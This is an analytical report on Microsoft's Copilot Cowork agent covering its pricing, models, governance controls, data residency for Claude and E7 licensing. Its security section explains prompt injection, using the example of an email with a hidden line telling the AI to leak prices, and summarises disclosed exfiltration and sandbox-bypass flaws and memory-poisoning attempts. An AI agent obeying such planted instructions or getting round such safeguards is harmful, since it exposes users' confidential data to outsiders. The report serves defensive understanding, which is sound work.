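When Microsoft began charging for Cowork by use on 16 June, it also promised a cheaper model, Cowork 1, "in the coming weeks". Microsoft described it as a secure, fine-tuned model, post-trained to handle everyday Copilot tasks "at a substantially lower cost". Post-training means taking a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and training it further for particular work. Once Cowork 1 was ready, Auto would use it for everyday requests and keep Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for slides and research. Microsoft also said in the announcement that Cowork 1 would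 remove "model bias", without explaining what that meant.

The idea is sensible because much office work consists of routine steps, such as finding a file, summarising a thread or proposing a meeting time. A small model trained on many examples of these steps could plausibly do them about as well as a large general one. Foley saw the idea as part of a pattern in which Microsoft positioned its own models as the low-cost option across its Copilot products. In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft was making its new MAI-Code-1-Flash the default in the Auto setting for individual users.

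There is no sign that Cowork 1 had shipped by late November. The release log, which runs to 24 August, lists it as "coming soon" and has no later entry for it. On 23 September, rquickenden wrote that Microsoft's own models were coming soon to Copilot. Microsoft's November post on Cowork lists the newest models but not Cowork 1, and Spataro wrote on the same day that employees could manually select models "from OpenAI or Anthropic". It seems unlikely that Microsoft had started using Cowork 1 inside Auto without announcing it, because it had promoted the model as a way to save money, and users would probably have seen the model's name on the label that shows which model wrote a response.

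Microsoft also didn't say in June which model Cowork 1 was built from. Foley described it as "Microsoft-developed" and hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but it could still be based on another company's model, as Microsoft-Decision-1 is on Alibaba's Qwen. Customers who budgeted in June expecting a cheaper model within weeks have had to save money in other ways, such as by choosing Sonnet or a lower effort level.

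### What remains of Anthropic's technology

"Built on Claude" is still a fair description of Cowork's origins, but not of how the product works now. Cowork consists of a data layer, one or more models and a harness, and Anthropic's role differs in each.

The data layer, Work IQ, was Microsoft's from the start. It sits on top of Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to an organisation's emails, files and calendars. Work IQ doesn't depend on Claude or Cowork, so it can stay the same when Microsoft adds or removes a model in Cowork. Since 16 June, Foley reports, customers have been able to pay to connect their own agents to Work IQ, and agents from other companies can use it too.

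Claude is now one of two main options for Cowork's model. The clearest evidence that Cowork can work without Claude is the version Microsoft released in November for its Government Community Cloud, a separate version of Microsoft 365 for US public bodies and their contractors. Microsoft (2026) says in *What's New in Microsoft Copilot* that this version of Cowork uses OpenAI models hosted in Azure's government cloud, and names no Anthropic model. Commercial customers still get Anthropic's newest models, often within days, and Claude may well do a large share of their tasks.

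The harness is the hardest part to assess. In March, Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork used the same agentic harness as Claude Cowork. Microsoft must have changed it considerably since then, because it now has to run OpenAI's models as well as Claude and coordinate subagents that use both. Microsoft's engineers have also rewritten at least part of the underlying software. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how they moved "our runtime" from Python to Rust, a programming language known for speed, while customers were using the product. A runtime is the software that executes an agent's steps, so it overlaps with the harness. A team that can replace it in a live product has a lot of control over the code. But the new runtime could still contain parts of Anthropic's design or call Anthropic's software for some steps, so the rewrite doesn't show that the harness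 is now entirely Microsoft's own.

Microsoft also has its own agent harness, which began as the harness of GitHub Copilot. On 28 October, Microsoft (2026) renamed it the Microsoft Copilot harness in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Two weeks later, *New Microsoft Copilot Harness* (Microsoft, 2026) presented it to developers who use Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI software. In Foundry, it can plan, run in a loop, call subagents and deliver finished reports, which is much of what Cowork does. It would make sense for Microsoft to run Cowork on it eventually, and Microsoft may already do so. But Microsoft introduced the harness as a tool for customers building their own agents, so the shared "Copilot" name is not evidence that Cowork uses it.

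Copilot Cowork's skills still use the SKILL.md format, and companies can bring over plugins they made for Claude Cowork. Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in this compatibility, but two programs can read the same files without sharing any code.

In its main product announcements of March, June and November, Microsoft did not say how much of Anthropic's harness Copilot Cowork still contained, whether GPT models ran in the same harness as Claude, or whether the product received Anthropic's improvements to Claude Cowork. So if Anthropic fixed a security flaw in Claude Cowork, a Copilot Cowork customer could not tell from these announcements whether the same flaw affected Microsoft's product.

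## What keeps Copilot Cowork within an organisation's rules?

Cowork acts under the account of the person who gives it a task, so it can open only what that person can open. It asks before it sends a message or schedules a meeting. Administrators decide who can use it, and Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, records its work. These safeguards help most when Cowork misunderstands a request and the user is paying attention, and less when an organisation lets too many people open its files or an attacker plants text for the agent to read.

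### The user's permissions

Cowork searches only what its user can already open, so a sales manager without access to the finance department's folder cannot use it to get in. Microsoft says in its application card that this prevents privilege escalation, which here means using the agent to reach data the user is not allowed to open.

Many employees can open far more than they need. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for security staff, lists common causes: Teams memberships that nobody removed, SharePoint sites open to the whole organisation, and OneDrive links that work for anyone who has them. An employee might never come across a salary spreadsheet on a forgotten site, but Cowork could find it in seconds and use it in a briefing.

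This problem is older than Cowork. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey of IT leaders in which 40% of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing.

Microsoft says customers set their own permissions, and it gives them tools to tighten them. Purview runs a weekly assessment for overshared data. In SharePoint, administrators can restrict a site to a named group, keep it out of Copilot's searches, or start access reviews for up to 100 sites at a time. Leaving permissions to customers is reasonable, since Microsoft cannot know who should see a particular folder, but it gives them a lot of work to do before they switch Cowork on.

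Permissions also control only what Cowork reads. If the sales manager is allowed to see two competing customers' prices, the permissions don't stop Cowork from putting one customer's prices in a document meant for the other, so someone has to catch the mistake before the document goes out.

### Approval before sensitive actions

Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". According to the application card, "each action" is visible in the conversation, but only "sensitive actions" need the user's approval.

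Microsoft's documents also give slightly different lists of sensitive actions. The card lists sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files. Microsoft's March notice to administrators adds declining or rescheduling meetings and moving files. A shorter Microsoft page on responsible AI gives only two examples, sending an email and posting in a Teams channel. These lists are compatible, but a customer cannot tell from them exactly which actions will trigger a prompt.

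In May, Willison (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could expose the user's files to an attacker. Microsoft may have allowed them because emailing yourself seems harmless. Not every action is visible either, because the log of steps leaves out some background operations.

Even a complete list of approvals would depend on people reading them. *Microsoft Built the Agent* (Barry, 2026) quotes Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular, who expects busy employees to "rubber-stamp" the prompts as they do cookie banners. Barry argues that people delegate long tasks because they lack time, so asking them to review each step gives back some of the work they wanted to avoid. Sherlock's prediction is believable, but he made it a few days after the Frontier preview opened, and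 Barry gives no figures on how often users reject an action.

Maria Potapkina, an AI coach whom Barry also interviewed, thinks approvals can work if the amount of review matches the risk. Cowork partly does this by putting a risk label on its prompts for medium-risk and high-risk actions, so an email to a customer can look different from a minor edit. But users can also approve several waiting actions together, which makes it easier to miss an important one.

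### Approvals that lapse

If the sales manager selects "Don't ask again" for follow-up emails, Cowork will ask for approval again in the next conversation. Microsoft designed it this way to limit the damage from an approval the user later regrets.

This works best in short conversations, because someone who returns to the same one over several days may have forgotten what they agreed to at the start. PromptArmor advises organisations to forbid the option for sending, posting, scheduling and changing files. That is safer, but users then see more prompts and are more tempted to approve them without reading.

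Each run of a scheduled task creates its own conversation, so approval given in one run should not carry over to the next. But for event-driven tasks, the freedom a user gives Cowork for a trigger lasts beyond a single conversation.

### The sandbox, the filters and the stop button

Cowork sometimes writes and runs small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment in Microsoft's cloud, so a faulty program cannot damage the user's laptop. The sandbox should also stop programs from contacting an outsider's server. But Cowork needs access to Outlook, SharePoint and any connected plugins to do its job, so the sandbox cannot cut it off from the data an attacker would most want.

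Content filters check requests and responses for hate speech, violence, sexual content, self-harm and protected material. They do little to catch ordinary business mistakes, such as an email that quotes the wrong price. Microsoft also gives the model standing instructions to decline inappropriate requests, but these work only if the model recognises them as inappropriate.

The pause and cancel controls help only if the user is watching. Cancelling stops the remaining steps but does not recall an email Cowork has already sent. A user who leaves Cowork running for two hours may find a mistake only after the last step.

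### What administrators control

Cowork is off by default, and an administrator has to enable usage-based billing to turn it on, according to Microsoft's page on governing Cowork. An administrator can also make Cowork visible without enabling it, so that employees can request access from inside the app. Microsoft recommends starting with a pilot group.

Of the features administrators control, plugins deserve the most attention because they can connect Cowork to services outside Microsoft 365. PromptArmor suggests blocking plugins that can change data in those services. It also suggests that an administrator review every custom skill, since Microsoft does not.

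In *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, Heil (2026), who writes about Microsoft 365, recommends treating skills like code, with owners, reviews and a record of changes. Heil would also discourage employees from connecting private accounts, such as personal Gmail. That seems sensible, because a private mailbox contains information the company has no reason to hold and many messages from strangers.

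All these settings apply to whole groups of users or tools, so an administrator can remove a plugin for the sales department but cannot check whether the manager's Thursday email goes to the right customer.

### What Purview records

Purview is the software that many organisations already use to track and protect information in Microsoft 365. Its audit log captures prompts and responses, and can include which Microsoft 365 files Cowork opened and their sensitivity labels. Microsoft's June guide to Purview and Cowork lists typical events, such as a user starting a conversation, sharing a skill, running a scheduled prompt or uploading a file. The log does not prevent the manager from including a figure in the briefing that they should not have used, but it may help an investigator find the file that the figure came from.

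Cowork's activity appeared in Purview's activity explorer, but not in its "Apps and agents" dashboard or on its AI observability page. An administrator who checked only the dashboard could have thought that nobody was using Cowork.

Sensitivity labels mark how carefully people should handle a document. A label can add a footer or restrict who can open the file. When Cowork creates a document from labelled material, the new document inherits the label.

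Suppose the manager's briefing draws on two files, with priority numbers that an administrator has set:

| File | Label | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes from the last meeting | General | 1 |
| Proposed prices | Confidential, which adds a footer | 3 |
| New briefing in Word | Confidential, with the same footer | 3 |

The briefing inherits the label with the higher number, even if only one line comes from the price file. If neither source had a label, the briefing would not inherit one. The labels' names don't affect the choice, so if an administrator ranks the labels wrongly, the briefing will inherit the wrong one. The manager can also replace the inherited label, or remove it unless the organisation makes labels compulsory.

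Microsoft's June guide lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as apps that support label inheritance, but does not mention Excel. A company that uses Cowork for financial analysis should therefore check whether its new spreadsheets receive a label.

The guide also says that Microsoft's AI apps can return encrypted data if the user has the right to view and extract it, whereas the application card says that Cowork cannot. The card is probably more accurate about Cowork as it was in June, but customers with many protected files should test this.

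Purview's eDiscovery tools find and preserve material for legal cases, so a court may one day read what employees typed into Cowork. If the customer later sued, the company's lawyers could search the manager's Cowork conversations, which Purview keeps in the manager's mailbox. They could also retrieve the files Cowork created, those the manager uploaded and the text of scheduled prompts.

Insider Risk Management looks for signs that someone inside the organisation is stealing data or leaking it, deliberately or by accident. Its policy template for risky AI use covers prompt injection attacks and access to protected material. Purview can replace employees' names with pseudonyms while analysts review the alerts. A person still has to act on an alert, and Cowork may finish a task before anyone has looked at the alert.

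### Data loss prevention arrived after the release

Data loss prevention (DLP) can stop an action instead of only recording it. An administrator writes a rule, such as "do not process prompts that contain debit card numbers". In an example from Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, an employee who breaks such a rule gets a message that the organisation has blocked that information.

Cowork did not have this protection when Microsoft released it to all customers. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* reports that DLP was "coming soon" on 16 June. Microsoft (2026) planned a preview for September and general release for October, according to its roadmap entry of 8 September. DLP had arrived by 9 November, when Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, described Cowork as part of the existing Copilot policies. Customers who adopted Cowork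 in June therefore went without DLP until at least September.

The protection still had large gaps at the start of December:

| Material | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts containing sensitive information | A policy can block them |
| Web searches based on such prompts | A policy can block them |
| Files and emails with sensitivity labels | A policy can stop Cowork from processing them |
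| Sensitive files and emails without labels | Microsoft plans a control for January 2027 |
| Files that users upload or link in a prompt | No scanning yet; Microsoft has announced a preview |

Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives the date for unlabelled files. Hoitingh reports the gap for uploaded files in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026) and expects most of the controls announced at the conference to enter preview in January.

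The uploads may matter more in daily use. A policy can block a customer's card number that the manager types into the message box, but it does not check the contents of uploaded files, such as a spreadsheet with 500 card numbers. For now, a company has to rely on telling its employees not to upload such files.

### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

Ordinary software can usually keep commands separate from data, so a spreadsheet program does not obey a sentence typed into a cell. But a language model receives the manager's request, the customer's emails and the contents of several files all as text, and has to work out which parts are instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material such as the emails or files. Training makes models better at ignoring these instructions but doesn't guarantee that they will, and an attacker can keep trying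 new wording.

A stranger could email the sales manager and hide a line in the message instructing any AI that reads it to pass on the company's prices. Even if the manager never opens the email, Cowork could come across it while searching for a customer's name. If the model mistakes the line for part of its task, it can use the manager's permissions to read the prices.

PromptArmor describes the danger as a combination of sensitive data, untrusted input and an insecure way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if it follows a malicious instruction. The customer briefing needs confidential prices and emails from outside the company, so it is hard to remove sensitive data or untrusted input without making Cowork much less useful. The remaining option is to restrict how Cowork can send information out, including by routes other than normal email.

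Approvals help here because the manager may notice an unfamiliar recipient. They help less if the hidden instruction changes a number in the briefing, since the manager could recognise the recipient and approve the email without noticing the wrong figure. PromptArmor also lists sources of untrusted text besides email, including Teams messages from guests, shared documents, meeting invitations, web pages, and data from plugins.

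Outsiders are already trying to manipulate AI assistants. Microsoft reports "numerous" attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memory, such as an instruction to favour one cloud provider. These attempts were meant to promote products rather than steal files, but they relied on the same confusion about whose instructions the assistant should follow.

Microsoft has added defences outside the model. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would detect prompt injection in messages and quarantine the clearest cases. This feature is on by default for customers with certain licences. In August, administrators got a preview setting that stops Copilot from using external emails in its answers. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, notes that it is off by default.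 The setting would remove a major source of attacks, but Copilot could no longer use customers' emails to answer a sales manager's questions. Asböck describes it for Copilot and Copilot Chat, so it may not apply to Cowork.

Microsoft also tested whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into taking unauthorised actions, such as emailing the wrong people. The application card describes these tests but does not give the results, so customers cannot tell how often the attacks succeeded.

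### Published weaknesses in Cowork

Security researchers have published at least three weaknesses in Cowork itself:

- In May 2026, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could obtain a user's files through Cowork, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix.
- PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* covers a weakness reported on 24 June that put any data Cowork could reach at risk, even after the user clicked stop, and that Microsoft confirmed on 19 August it had mitigated.
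- In a conference talk that Heil described on 11 November, the security company Altered Security showed that an attacker with access to a user's account could misuse Cowork to collect private information, and said that Microsoft was rolling out more protection.

The sandbox weakness is the most worrying of these because two safeguards failed at once. PromptArmor reported it eight days after the general release, so paying customers were using Cowork during the eight weeks Microsoft took to confirm the mitigation. The Altered Security attack needed a break-in first and, according to Heil, a lot of trial and error.

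All three were demonstrations by researchers, and none of these accounts describes a theft from a real customer. PromptArmor sells security monitoring for AI products, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to such problems. But Microsoft confirmed the sandbox weakness, which is good evidence that at least that one was real.

### Findings on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a whole

Cowork is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot and reads much of the same data. A flaw in Copilot's chat window may still be absent from Cowork, which has its own harness and tools. The following findings concern the wider Copilot family:

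- In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Aim Security had found a flaw called EchoLeak that put emails, spreadsheets and chats at risk, and Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers.
- From 21 January 2026, a coding error led Copilot Chat to summarise confidential emails despite DLP policies meant to prevent this, as Microsoft acknowledged to Fox News.
- Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reported on 30 July that a researcher's attack could corrupt Word reports and spread between files, and that two Microsoft fixes had not closed the underlying flaw.
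- In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered a finding by the security company Varonis that put sensitive data at risk, which Microsoft had patched.
- On 3 December, Cato AI Labs disclosed three attacks, together called ReLeak, that put confidential work data at risk, and Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

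Cato knew of no real attacks that used ReLeak, but Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes its researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. Their criticism is partly justified, because although Microsoft has fixed most of the individual flaws, researchers keep finding new ways to make Copilot follow an outsider's instructions. They will probably find more, and some may affect Cowork.

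### Undoing mistakes and answering for them

Critics also ask how companies would deal with Cowork's mistakes. Barry argued in April that companies should keep it away from regulated reporting, legal approvals, financial data and customer-facing work where errors have consequences, at least until there are better tools for monitoring it and undoing its changes. Sherlock expected the approval model to fail the first time an agent took an irreversible action that nobody had really reviewed.

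Microsoft does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but it says in the application card that approval ensures Cowork takes "no irreversible action" without explicit human consent. It also says Cowork is not meant for work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings or medical decisions, so Microsoft and its critics are closer on the riskiest tasks than they first appear.

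Consent before an action is still a poor substitute for being able to undo it. Version histories make edits to Office files easy to reverse, but users can't undo telling a customer the wrong prices. If Cowork changes a record through a plugin, the user depends on the outside system's history to reverse the change.

Long tasks make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose Cowork moves 60 files, edits four documents and reschedules three meetings for the wrong project. The card describes controls for pausing, resuming and cancelling a task, but no command that reverses all of it. The manager would have to use the conversation and the version histories to reverse the changes one at a time.

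Sherlock wants companies to treat Cowork like a new employee, with its own identity, permissions and record of its actions. Cowork instead works under the user's identity, which keeps it from having more access than the user. Microsoft tells organisations to make sure users know they are responsible for the actions they approve. However, a colleague who gets a badly judged message from the manager's account may not know that an agent wrote it. The audit log can help an investigator find out, but the colleague would normally have to ask the manager.

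## Where do the data go when Claude does the work?

When Claude handles a step of a Cowork task, text from the customer's emails and files goes to servers that Anthropic runs, mainly in the United States. Microsoft's contract has covered this processing since January 2026. By the end of the year, Microsoft plans to move the processing to Europe for customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). On 9 December it will also turn Claude on for organisations in these countries and the UK that have not chosen whether to use it.

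### From Anthropic's terms to Microsoft's

Claude came to Microsoft 365 Copilot in September 2025, six months before Microsoft announced Cowork. Administrators had to opt in, and Anthropic hosted the models outside Microsoft's environment, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice on PUPUWEB. Customers used Claude under Anthropic's commercial terms, so companies that had already approved Microsoft's contract had a second one to review. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) quotes Microsoft's warning that its customer agreements and its commitments on data residency, audits, service levels and copyright did not apply.

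On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor. Microsoft's Product Terms and its Data Protection Addendum, which covers how it handles customers' data, now apply to Claude in Copilot. Microsoft also extended its copyright commitment to Claude's output in Microsoft 365 Copilot. If something goes wrong, customers can hold Microsoft to their existing contract.

Under that contract, Anthropic may use the data only to provide the service Microsoft hired it for. Microsoft says it assesses subprocessors before they start and monitors them afterwards. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) adds that customers' data are not used to train generative AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like Copilot. A sales manager's price list should therefore not be used to train a later version of Claude. Customers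 can't inspect Anthropic's servers to confirm this, so they depend on Microsoft's checks.

The change of terms also meant that companies in the EU, EFTA and the UK that had already accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again, because Microsoft set the new switch to off in those regions. Microsoft closed the old arrangement completely on 1 May. *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, a post by the Spanish IT company Everywan, notes that some firms' recorded decisions no longer had any effect.

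### The route from SharePoint to Anthropic's servers

The sales manager's files stay where the company stores them, but at each step the harness sends Claude the request with relevant passages from emails, meeting notes or price lists. By the end of a long task, much of the company's history with a customer may have passed through Anthropic's servers.

In January, two months before the Cowork announcement, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that those servers were mostly in Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud data centres, mainly in the US. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026), updated four days before Cowork's general release, still described the data as leaving Azure.

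It is less clear whose data centres serve Copilot now. Anthropic's list of suppliers, which ConductAtlas reproduced in July, names Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure for all its products. Some of Copilot's requests to Claude may therefore run in Microsoft's data centres, but the list does not show which host serves which customer. Even on Azure, Anthropic could be operating the model, and Microsoft's promise that data do not leave Microsoft covers only models that it both hosts and operates.

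### Regional defaults, before and after 9 December

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Lamanna says it goes beyond what regulations require. A company can therefore comply with European data protection law without it, and being inside the boundary does not prove compliance. Everywan quotes Microsoft's warning that some data will still leave the region in limited circumstances.

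Claude fell outside the boundary when Anthropic became a subprocessor, so Microsoft left it off by default in the EU and EFTA. Microsoft also left it off by default in the UK, which is not part of the boundary. Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026) reports that customers in the UK, Australia, India and Japan could get a separate commitment to process Copilot data within their own country by the end of 2025. That commitment did not cover Claude either. Microsoft made no regional exception for Australia, India or Japan, so Claude could be on by default even for customers there who cared where their data went.

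Microsoft's June documentation is now out of date on the European defaults. These are the positions for ordinary Claude models at the start of December:

| Customer | Default until 8 December 2026 | From 9 December, if nobody has made a choice | Where Claude processes the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most commercial customers elsewhere | On | On | Mainly the US, on the January evidence |
| EU and EFTA | Off | On for all users | Moving inside the EU Data Boundary during December |
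| UK | Off | On for all users | The US |
| Government and sovereign clouds | Unavailable | Not part of the change | Does not apply |

Microsoft's June documentation says Claude is unavailable in government clouds and in sovereign clouds, which are separate versions of the company's services for countries with strict rules on data. That fits with Microsoft's choice of OpenAI's models for the government version of Cowork.

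The European change came with little warning. On 5 November, Lamanna announced Claude's move into the EU Data Boundary and still described it as off by default in Europe. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn Claude on unless an administrator had disabled it. Companies that had already chosen to give Claude to all users, no users or particular groups keep that setting. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) says the move removes an important compliance concern for many European organisations, but advises administrators to review their settings before the deadline. Administrators can still turn Claude off after the deadline, but employees may have used it for several days by then.

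Under the new default, Claude is on for UK customers, but their data are not processed in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reports that Anthropic processes the data in the US. On 2 December, ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* said that Microsoft had not announced a commitment to process Claude's data in the UK. In January, Microsoft had treated where the data were processed as a reason to keep Claude off in Europe. That location has not changed for the UK, so the new default is harder to justify there than in the EU.

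None of this switches on Cowork itself, which an administrator still has to enable separately.

### The separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint

In April, Microsoft added a second switch for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK. It controls Claude only in Copilot inside Excel and PowerPoint, with Word due to follow in the summer. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that Microsoft would turn the switch on from 4 May and that processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary.

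The default depended partly on when a customer signed up. Microsoft turned the switch on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026 and told customers with older tenants to look up their default in its notices to administrators. Everywan points out that two companies on the same street, with the same subscription, could have different settings because one had signed up a few weeks later.

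Microsoft also says that Claude is unavailable unless the customer has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor, so Everywan does not conclude that European spreadsheets were going to the US without anyone's consent. If Microsoft's statement is right, the subprocessor setting is the main switch and overrides the smaller one. But Microsoft's two statements are hard to reconcile, and an administrator could reasonably have misread them.

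Microsoft is retiring this setting on 9 December and moving customers who used it to "All users". The setting never gave Cowork access to Claude, but a company that accepted Claude in Excel as a compromise will then have it across Copilot, including in Cowork if Cowork is on, unless an administrator chooses otherwise.

### Models that keep the data

Microsoft's contract does not cover every Claude model. For some of the most advanced, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic must keep customers' data for a time. In its June documentation, Microsoft calls these "Preview models with Data Retention". Microsoft says Anthropic acts as an independent processor for them, handling the data under its own commercial terms and data protection agreement. Customers were in roughly the same position in September 2025.

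Everywan summarises how long Anthropic keeps the data:

- It keeps most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.
- If its safety systems flag a possible breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years.
- It can keep the scores from those safety checks for up to seven years.

Anthropic does not train models on the retained data without the customer's express permission. It keeps the data to check for misuse of its most capable models and applies the 30-day rule on every platform that offers them, according to Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. That is a reasonable safety measure, but it weakens confidentiality. If the sales manager used Fable 5 for the customer briefing, passages from the price list could stay with Anthropic for a month after the meeting, and a false alarm could extend that to two years.

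Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, reported in June that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the model. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*, described the restriction as temporary and attributed it to a fear of exposing sensitive information in Anthropic's systems. That month, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to Frontier customers as an option in Cowork.

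These models are off by default everywhere, and the change on 9 December does not affect them. Microsoft warns that they may process data outside the customer's region and advises against using preview models for production work. An administrator can still enable them quickly. *Copilot*, an article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, argues that the danger is ticking the box without noticing that it changes who is contractually responsible for the data. Microsoft's documentation names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only as examples, so administrators should check which terms apply to Fable 5.2, which Cowork gained in November.

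### A German firm that wants Cowork

Suppose a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart wants to give Cowork to its 20 salespeople. It has used Microsoft 365 for years, and nobody has touched the Anthropic setting. In October, its administrator would have had three decisions to make:

1. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, under "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors", allow Anthropic for the sales group. Microsoft lets administrators limit each provider to chosen users and groups, but this setting covers all of a provider's ordinary models together.
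2. Enable Cowork and its usage-based billing for the same group.
3. Leave the models with data retention off.

After the first step, Microsoft's promise to process the salespeople's data in Europe would no longer have applied when Claude did the work. The files would have stayed in European storage, and Microsoft's contract and its commitment on training would still have applied, but passages from customers' emails could have gone to the US. If the firm had promised its own customers that their data would stay in the EU, it would have had to change that promise or do without Claude.

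In December, once the move is complete, the firm should be able to use Claude in Cowork with processing inside the boundary. However, Microsoft turns Claude on by default on 9 December and has promised the move only by the end of the year, so Claude could be on before the move is complete. A cautious administrator could select "No users" now and allow the sales group once Microsoft confirms that European processing has begun.

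Lamanna's announcement covers processing within Europe, so it does not help if the firm needs its data to stay in Germany. According to Everywan, customers who have bought Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several regions, fall entirely outside the EU Data Boundary. If the firm bought Multi-Geo for a branch in Ohio, then moving Claude into the boundary won't give it the commitment it expects.

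### Can the firm use Cowork without Claude?

Cowork can now run on OpenAI's models, but it is unclear whether a commercial customer can turn Anthropic off completely and keep Cowork. The March preview required customers to accept Anthropic, and Microsoft's June documentation still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models. Microsoft also warns that some features may stop working without them. The Stuttgart firm could find out by giving Cowork to two employees outside the group allowed to use Claude.

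If that works, the firm still has to decide who should run the OpenAI models. Microsoft has always run some of them itself on Azure. Since July, OpenAI has also been a subprocessor that can run models for Copilot on its own infrastructure, starting with GPT-5.6. The options differ in ways that the model picker may not show:

| Models | Who operates them | Whose terms apply | EU Data Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
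| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Inside |
| OpenAI-operated models | OpenAI | Microsoft's | Inside, with some exceptions |
| Ordinary Claude models | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Moving inside during December |
| Claude models with data retention | Anthropic | Anthropic's | No commitment |

Choosing a GPT model could therefore replace one subprocessor with another. *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026) reports that in August the OpenAI-operated models lacked, among other things, any commitment to process data within one country and several security and compliance certifications that Azure's versions have. Microsoft turned these models on automatically for many commercial customers on 24 July, while others had to opt in. Directions on Microsoft (2026) found it unclear how users would tell the OpenAI-operated models from the Azure versions.

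To keep all model processing with Microsoft, the firm would have to set both Anthropic and OpenAI to "No users" and rely on the Azure models. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) says that this setting does not affect the Azure models, but that GPT-5.6's availability on Azure may differ between Copilot products. The firm might therefore get an older model in Cowork, or none.

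For most German firms, that is a lot of trouble to avoid a model that will soon process their data in Europe anyway. A British firm with a commitment to UK processing has more reason to try, because neither Claude nor the OpenAI-operated models come with that commitment.

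## What is Microsoft 365 E7, and what does the bundle save?

Microsoft 365 E7 is a subscription that combines E5, previously Microsoft's top office plan for large organisations, with Copilot and tools for governing AI agents. Microsoft announced it alongside Cowork on 9 March 2026 and has sold it since 1 May for 99 dollars per user per month. That is 18 dollars less than buying the parts separately at current list prices. Microsoft bills Cowork use separately.

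### From E3 and E5 to E7

Before E7, large organisations mainly chose between two plans, E3 and E5. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier*, E3 covers the familiar office applications and storage, while E5 adds advanced security and a few more applications, such as the data analysis tool Power BI Pro. Microsoft launched E5 in December 2015 and did not add another enterprise tier for more than ten years.

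In the meantime, Microsoft sold many new features as add-ons. Foley (2023) reported in *Is Microsoft 365 E7 waiting in the wings?* that licensing analysts called this "batteries not included", because customers expected such features to come with E3 or E5. SAMexpert argues in *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026) that Microsoft tends to bundle products that sell poorly alone. It added Power BI Pro and the Teams phone service to E5 in this way, and has now added Copilot to E7.

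E7 has four main parts:

| Part | What it does | List price per user per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | Office applications, email and storage, with advanced security and compliance tools | 60 dollars (57 until 30 June 2026) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | AI assistance in chat and in the office applications | 30 dollars |
| Agent 365 | Registers, monitors and secures AI agents | 15 dollars |
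| Entra Suite | Controls which systems people can reach, and secures their connections to the internet and to company networks | 12 dollars |

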